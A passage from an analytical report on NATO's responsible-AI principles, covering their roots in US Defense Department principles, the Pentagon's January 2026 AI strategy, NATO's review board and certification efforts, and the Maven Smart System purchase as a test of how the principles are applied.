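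NATO's drafters probably consulted both the Defense Innovation Board's proposal and the final American text. The board wrote that its principles arose from "existing and widely accepted ethical and legal commitments", and NATO's introduction has almost the same phrase, with "policy" added. NATO's strategy also calls for testing "robustness", as the board had proposed, where the Defense Department's final text has "effectiveness". But NATO uses the word "care", which is in the department's text and not in the board's proposal.

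Other sources could have contributed to what NATO added to the American principles. Stanley-Lockman compared national documents and found explainability in French and British texts and accountability in a Canadian one. Neither word is in the five American principles. NATO research staff had also taken an interest in explainability. Lawfulness has several possible models. One is the 2019 UN guiding principles on autonomous weapons, which also cover human-machine interaction, another NATO addition. NATO has since linked its own principles to the UN ones. Another is a 2020 defence report on ethical AI from Australia, which is not a NATO member. Law was one of the report's five headings.

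None of this proves who suggested what. Evidence of work with other international bodies is thin too. In 2021, while NATO was finishing the strategy, its deputy secretary general appeared on a panel with the head of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, and the EU's ambassador to Washington, but this doesn't show that either organisation influenced the text. American officials had a more direct channel through the AI Partnership for Defense, a regular forum that the Pentagon's AI centre began running in September 2020 to "shape what responsible AI looks like". Britain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, France and Norway were among the Allies at its first meeting, and Germany and the Netherlands had joined by May 2021.

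NATO's statement that the principles are based on "Allied approaches" is true but incomplete. They are based mainly on the principles of the United States, which is itself an Ally. The other Allies accepted most of the American wording, added lawfulness and explainability, and removed the parts that would have interfered most with their own ministries.

### The Pentagon's new strategy of January 2026

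On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, head of what the second Trump administration calls the Department of War, sent senior officials and commanders a six-page AI strategy. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a briefing for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes it as one of three coordinated memoranda issued that day. The strategy (Department of War, 2026) has only one passage on "responsible AI", under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

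Hegseth gives the term a new meaning there. The department must not use models whose "ideological 'tuning'" makes their answers less truthful, and it must use models whose suppliers do not restrict lawful military use. Hegseth told the CDAO to set benchmarks for objectivity within 90 days. He gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services.

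A company that accepts such a term can't forbid the Pentagon to use its model for choosing targets, for example, if that use is legal. The Pentagon could still hold itself to a stricter standard than the law, but if it did not, the supplier's rules would no longer provide a second check. In a later round of deals, eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, agreed to "lawful operational use" of their technology in classified settings, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*.

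The memorandum does not withdraw or mention the 2020 principles. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) notes that Hegseth also did not explicitly rescind the department's long-standing preference for human control, but warns that commanders may now interpret it differently or ignore it. Hegseth did put the principles at risk, though, by ordering the CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memorandum and by creating a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The ethical principles are department policy, so the board could presumably waive rules based on them.

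Later evidence about their status is mixed. The 2020 announcement is still on the department's website, in a historical collection with a warning that some information may be outdated. A Department of the Air Force page apparently still listed the older responsible-AI documents after January. In June President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), it calls for national security AI systems to be "robust, steerable, controllable" and for clear lines of accountability. These requirements are close to three of NATO's principles, though the fact sheet presents them as part of an effort to adopt AI faster.

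In October a congressional watchdog reported that, by officials' own account, weapons and other Pentagon projects did not always adhere closely to the department's AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). This suggests that some guidelines were still in place. The same month the Pentagon sent its buyers guidance on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in AI (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). By late November the CDAO had been renamed the Super Intelligence Office and had a redesigned website. Experts wanted it to share more with the public, as the CDAO used to (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*). There is no clear public record that the department has formally withdrawn the five principles or that its current leaders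 have reaffirmed them.

### What the change means for the NATO commitment

The United States still appears to be formally committed to NATO's six principles. This commitment is separate from the five US principles, and NATO restated it for all Allies in 2024. Hegseth's memorandum does not mention it, and one defence department cannot amend a NATO text through an internal order. But the commitment is political, so its value depends on whether the Pentagon acts on it.

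Lawfulness is the easiest principle to reconcile with the new strategy, since "any lawful use" already excludes unlawful ones. The other five are meant to add requirements beyond the law, so a department that treated legality as the only test would be meeting only one of its six commitments.

The most direct conflict is over reliability. Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release and available to three million military and civilian staff. The memorandum lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to remove, and says that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That pace is compatible with NATO's requirement of lifelong testing only if the Pentagon can define each new model's uses and repeat the tests in under a month. That may be realistic for office software, but would be much harder for a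 system that helps to choose targets.

The conflict over bias is less certain. Hegseth objects to ideological adjustments, not to measuring whether a target-recognition system makes more mistakes about one group of people than another, and such errors make the system a worse weapon. But in the same passage he rejects "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion", while NATO's published summary singles out bias by gender and ethnicity, so a cautious contractor might avoid the subject of bias altogether.

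In 2021, the other Allies adopted wording that the Pentagon had written and was working to apply. They could look to American practice to see what a phrase like "testing and assurance" meant. They now have less reason to assume that the Pentagon interprets the wording as they do. An Ally that receives an American AI tool would need to ask for the test records of the exact version it is getting.

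## How the principles are applied, and how outside observers judged the strategy

Allies can trust each other's test records more easily if they all check for the same things. NATO created the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to work out what they should check. On 13 October 2022, a year after adopting the strategy, defence ministers agreed to set up the board. NATO announced that its first task was to write a "user-friendly" certification standard for new AI and data projects.

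### The Review Board and the certification standard

Each Ally nominates one member of the Review Board, who may come from government, a university, a company or civil society. According to NATO (2023), the early members included lawyers, engineers, military personnel and ethics experts, and Finland and Sweden took part before they joined the alliance.

The board's role is advisory. NATO's published founding summary gives it three aims: to build trust in military AI, to turn the six principles into practical tools, and to let Allies and NATO staff exchange experience. The summary mentions no power to stop a project, and it says the board's work must not "raise unnecessary barriers to adopting AI at the speed of relevance". This is reasonable if it means avoiding duplicate paperwork, but the summary does not explain which barriers are necessary and includes no instruction against checks that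 are too easy to pass.

The NATO Enterprise has firmer obligations than the Allies. The people who run its AI projects must periodically assess how well they follow the principles, and NATO bodies must comply with the certification standard "once issued". Allies may choose to use the same tools. The compulsory checks therefore do not cover most of the alliance's weapons and sensors, which the Allies own.

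Self-assessment has a weakness, since a project's owner knows the system best but usually wants it to go ahead. Street and Bjelogrlic's idea of bringing in outside reviewers for high-risk projects would help, but the founding summary does not require this. No completed self-assessment appears to be public.

The certification standard was to be a process standard. It would cover the steps a team followed, such as recording its data sources and testing the system for its intended use, without setting a score the finished product must reach. For the invented vehicle-spotting tool, a certificate could confirm that the makers had measured how often it gave false alarms in snow, and an Ally receiving the tool could then ask for the figure.

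The Review Board began work on the standard at its first meeting, on 7 February 2023, and NATO expected to finish it by the end of that year. There is no public sign that it did. NATO's timeline of its technology work, updated on 30 November 2026, records the start of the standard but no completion. In the July 2024 revision of the strategy, NATO still planned to identify existing testers and certification bodies and to develop a "baseline recommendation" on testing and certification, which suggests it had no working standard yet. The NATO Innovation Fund's *NIF Responsible Investment Strategy* (2026) describes NATO as still "building relevant frameworks" for AI and other technologies. NATO may have issued a version internally, but it had announced the standard as a help to industry across the alliance, and most companies cannot follow an unpublished standard.

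### The toolkit and the test centres

NATO has a toolkit for responsible AI. The Pentagon published its own Responsible AI Toolkit online in November 2023, an interactive checklist for programme managers covering the relevant law, ethics and good practice. About a year later Matthew Johnson, who then directed the Pentagon's work on responsible AI, said his team had developed a version with NATO and matched it to the six principles. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing ‘Responsible AI’ guides for defense, intelligence, interagency — even allies* adds that the NATO version is not public. It is unclear whether the Pentagon still helps maintain it, since the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy uses "responsible AI" to mean something else.

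Johnson also gave a practical reason for Allies to want common checks. If two countries' processes match, one may be able to accept a model the other has certified without retesting it. This would save time when forces need to connect their systems quickly, and it gives governments a self-interested reason to use voluntary tools. Accepting another country's certification works only if each country can see how the other did its tests.

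In March 2024 DIANA expanded its network of test centres from 90 to 182, across 28 Allied countries. The centres serve start-ups working on many technologies, so their number is a poor measure of NATO's capacity to test AI. The 2024 revision proposed using them in an alliance-wide system for testing AI, and stated that Allied facilities "need to be able to determine" whether an application meets the principles, which suggests that not all of them could. In March 2026 a separate NATO testing range for uncrewed systems, in Latvia, began its first testing campaign. NATO's short notice about the range does not mention the principles. NATO has not published the testing protocols that van Weel envisaged for the DIANA centres.

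### Two users of the principles

The NATO Innovation Fund, a one-billion-euro venture capital fund backed by 24 Allies, gives the most detailed public account of how it applies the principles. Before investing, it assesses a company, its business strategy and its technology against them, and examines the company's leadership and the harm its product could do. It then agrees an action plan with the company and reviews responsible use every year. A company that does badly could lose an investment, a heavier penalty than anything in the Review Board's founding summary. However, these checks cover only companies that seek the fund's investment, and its published policy contains no pass mark.

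Among the Allies, the Netherlands has been fairly open about how it applies the principles. In May 2026 ministers told the Dutch senate that the NATO principles form part of defence policy on AI, alongside legal reviews of new weapons and a standard method for developing AI (Eerste Kamer, *Nota naar aanleiding van het verslag*, 2026). Two days earlier they had told the lower house that the ministry was still investigating how to verify and validate military AI (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van de leden Jagtenberg en El Boujdaini*, 2026). More than four years after the strategy, an Ally that takes the principles seriously was still working out how to test for them, which suggests that the delays at NATO have technical as well as bureaucratic causes.

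### What later NATO texts did to the principles

The 2024 revision still required AI adoption to be "in accordance with" the six principles. Its main additions concerned testing and generative AI, which produces text, code, images and sound. NATO called it "vital" to use such technologies, where applicable, as soon as possible. The revision's desired outcomes are firmer about adoption than about responsibility. For responsible use, it calls for "a growing range" of standards, assessment templates and other tools, which NATO could achieve by adding one template. For adoption, it calls for "measurable steps" to put AI into Allied forces through commitments in NATO's defence planning.

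In June 2025 NATO leaders endorsed a Rapid Adoption Action Plan, under which Allies should bring new technology into their forces within 24 months. The plan encourages them to accept more risk in doing so, but also provides for NATO approval standards that would build trust in new products.

The Alliance Digital Strategy of January 2026 uses looser wording, promising to promote and accelerate AI in NATO's digital services "with consideration for" the principles. An official can consider a principle without acting in accordance with it. The change may be only careless drafting, because the same document also lists "adhering to principles of responsible use" among the alliance's priorities and does not amend the AI strategy.

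None of the digital strategy's published measures of progress tracks the six principles, which is more worrying than the strategy's wording. The measures cover security and privacy, the military gains from adopting AI, the share of missions that use cloud services, and the number of staff with digital certificates, among other things. NATO can add more measures later, but until it does, a manager could meet every published target without having completed a self-assessment.

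The alliance's innovation page of 30 November 2026 still lists all six principles and describes the Review Board as the "focal point" of NATO's work on responsible AI.

### The Maven purchase as a test case

In March 2025 NATO bought the Maven Smart System from Palantir, an American data-analysis company. Maven gathers information from many secret and public sources into one searchable database. A staff officer can look up a friendly unit's supplies, for example, or data on a potential target, without searching several incompatible systems. It grew out of the Pentagon's Maven image-recognition software but is a separate product, as Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) explains.

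Maven is a good test of the principles because it belongs to the NATO Enterprise, where the checks are compulsory, and because its uses include targeting. The purchase was one of the fastest in NATO's history, taking six months from the first statement of the requirement. NCIA, the NATO agency that bought Maven, promises in *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) that commanders will be able to use AI "safely and securely", but the announcement does not mention the six principles or the Review Board.

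NATO's Maven Smart System reached what NATO calls full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026. The Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) reports that Maven had met all the requirements of Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations, and that a separate board had cleared it for NATO's classified network. Staff had also tested it in several exercises. These checks bear on reliability and security, but they do not show who is responsible for a bad recommendation or whether the system makes more mistakes about some groups of people than others.

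NATO reported no assessment against the six principles when it bought Maven or when it declared the system ready. It may well have done one, since project owners are supposed to assess their own projects and NATO does not normally publish the results. But it announced the security clearance without revealing secrets, and it could have announced an assessment the same way.

A proper assessment would be difficult because the reliability principle requires defined uses, while Maven is a platform that can run any AI model, including those of the French company Mistral and the American company Meta. Colonel Arnel David, the American officer who directs NATO's Maven task force, said that the clearance allowed NATO to use Maven "for everything, including exercises, missions, and activities". He was talking about security, not about whether Maven is good enough for each task. NATO would have to test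 each use separately and repeat the tests when it changed the model.

The need for such tests is growing. By late November 2026 everyone in Allied Command Operations had access to Maven, and NATO planned to extend it to the whole Enterprise, according to Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle*. David told Forces News that the main obstacle was a "frozen middle" of officers who preferred to stick with PowerPoint. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, also quoted David on connecting a "multinational sensor-shooter kill chain", in which one country's sensors could find targets for another country's weapons. Vice Admiral Morley was more cautious, telling Janes that NATO was "at the foothills" of understanding what Maven could do and should use AI to improve decisions under clear constraints.

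Allied governments' own doubts about Maven have mostly concerned dependence on an American supplier. In April 2026, the head of Germany's military cyber command ruled out buying it for now, as Prothom Alo's *German military evaluating 30 AI tool for introduction from 2027* reports, and Euronews (2026) describes French tests of a rival system called Arcadia. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Tweesporenbeleid ‘AI-Decision Support System’* (2026), an internal policy note, sets three conditions for "responsible" use of Palantir's software while a European system is in preparation: security-screened Dutch staff, Dutch control of the data, and access to metadata only. These conditions protect Dutch secrets but don't address whether the software can tell a farm truck from a military vehicle.

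### Secrecy, enforcement and delay

Outside observers raised several of these problems early. Kaushik's review for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, *NATO Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2021), called the strategy "a step in the right direction" a month after its adoption, but noted that the public could read only a summary, which did not mention lethal autonomous weapons. NATO partly addressed that gap with its 2022 autonomy plan. Kaushik also asked whether an Ally could count as a "state actor" that uses AI maliciously, citing Turkish drones in Libya as an example. The 2024 revision does not directly resolve this question, but it replaces "malicious use" with "adversarial use" in the relevant aim, which suggests that the aim refers to NATO's opponents.

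CSIS likewise urged NATO to be more open about what the six principles mean. NATO argues that armed forces need to keep some information secret. The Dutch government similarly cited operational security when it refused to describe its trial of Maven. The need for secrecy is a good reason to withhold details of a targeting system but a poor reason to withhold a blank checklist, especially since the Pentagon published the original online.

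CSIS observed that NATO has no mechanism for enforcing AI standards, and that Allies differ in their ethical views, their sense of threat and their technical infrastructure. As an alliance of sovereign states, NATO was never going to police its members, but it does have some leverage. Under the 2026 digital strategy, guidance that is normally voluntary for Allies becomes mandatory when they join the shared networks NATO uses for operations. At present the strategy calls only for "consideration" of the principles, but NATO could require test evidence before anyone connects an AI system to such a network.

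Kaushik called implementation the "sixty-four thousand dollar question". Nikos Loutas, NATO's head of data and AI policy, later answered such doubts by saying that the Review Board exists to ensure the principles are not just theoretical. The Philippine News Agency carried the interview in *NATO's AI strategy focuses on responsible use*. But van Weel had set a stricter test in 2021, saying that principles "need to be verifiable as well". Air & Space Forces Magazine treated the verification plan as the difference between NATO's list and the similar American one. Outsiders can now verify that the Review Board exists, but not that any particular system has passed its checks.

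The pace of technology explains some of the delay. Berger (2025), in *NATO’s Strategy for Employing Artificial Intelligence in Defense*, lists it among the alliance's main challenges, along with the lack of a global framework for military AI. Nguyen (2024), in *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO*, a presentation by a NATO adviser, also lists technology outpacing rules and standards as a problem. Rapid change is a better excuse for the lack of numerical thresholds than for the missing process standard, because a rule that a team must write down its intended use and test for it does not go out of date when a new model appears.

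### Speed and shared decisions

A broader objection is that NATO now puts speed ahead of responsibility. The instruction about barriers, the 24-month deadline and the Maven purchase all support this objection. Officials would answer that responsibility supports speed, as Christie argued in 2020, because commanders will use a tool more readily if they have reason to trust it. That is plausible, and it gives NATO a reason to finish checking tools before it expands their use. NATO has publicly reported Maven's wider use, but it has not publicly reported the checks.

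The academic Jessica Dorsey worries about the speed of targeting. Kort.news' *NAVO omarmt omstreden AI-systeem van Palantir* (2026), an AI-written summary of a report by the Dutch broadcaster NOS, gives her example of the attack on Iran, in which the US military used Maven widely and hit 5,000 targets in 96 hours. That left an average of about 70 seconds to verify each target. The average overstates the problem if many teams worked at once, since 20 teams would have had about 23 minutes per target. The example also comes from American practice, not NATO's. Judging human control of Maven still requires knowing how many people check the targets and how long they take. A Palantir executive replied to critics that NATO keeps full control of the platform and that it has no back door, which addresses fears about the supplier but not Dorsey's concern about speed.

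Oktenli (2026), in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, thinks the principles are "real and serious" but do not settle whose rules apply when Allies fight together. If one Ally requires a person to approve every strike and another lets a weapon attack on its own within an agreed area, linking their systems into a single chain from sensor to weapon may involve the first Ally in a strike that its rules forbid. Responsibility could then lie with the country that owned the weapon, the country that supplied the data, or the commander who configured the network. The coalition's commander would ordinarily decide whose rules apply, but Oktenli argues that such systems are meant to act faster than a commander can.

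Oktenli acknowledges that this is not yet a crisis, but wants each Ally to declare its limits in machine-readable form before joining a shared system. The system would apply the strictest limit by default and log which limit it used. Allies would also rehearse disagreements in exercises. Under the default, one cautious government could slow everyone's response to an incoming attack. Some governments may also not want to reveal their limits, even to friends. The log and the rehearsals would be much easier to agree on, and they would give the Allies evidence of how far their readings of the principles differ.
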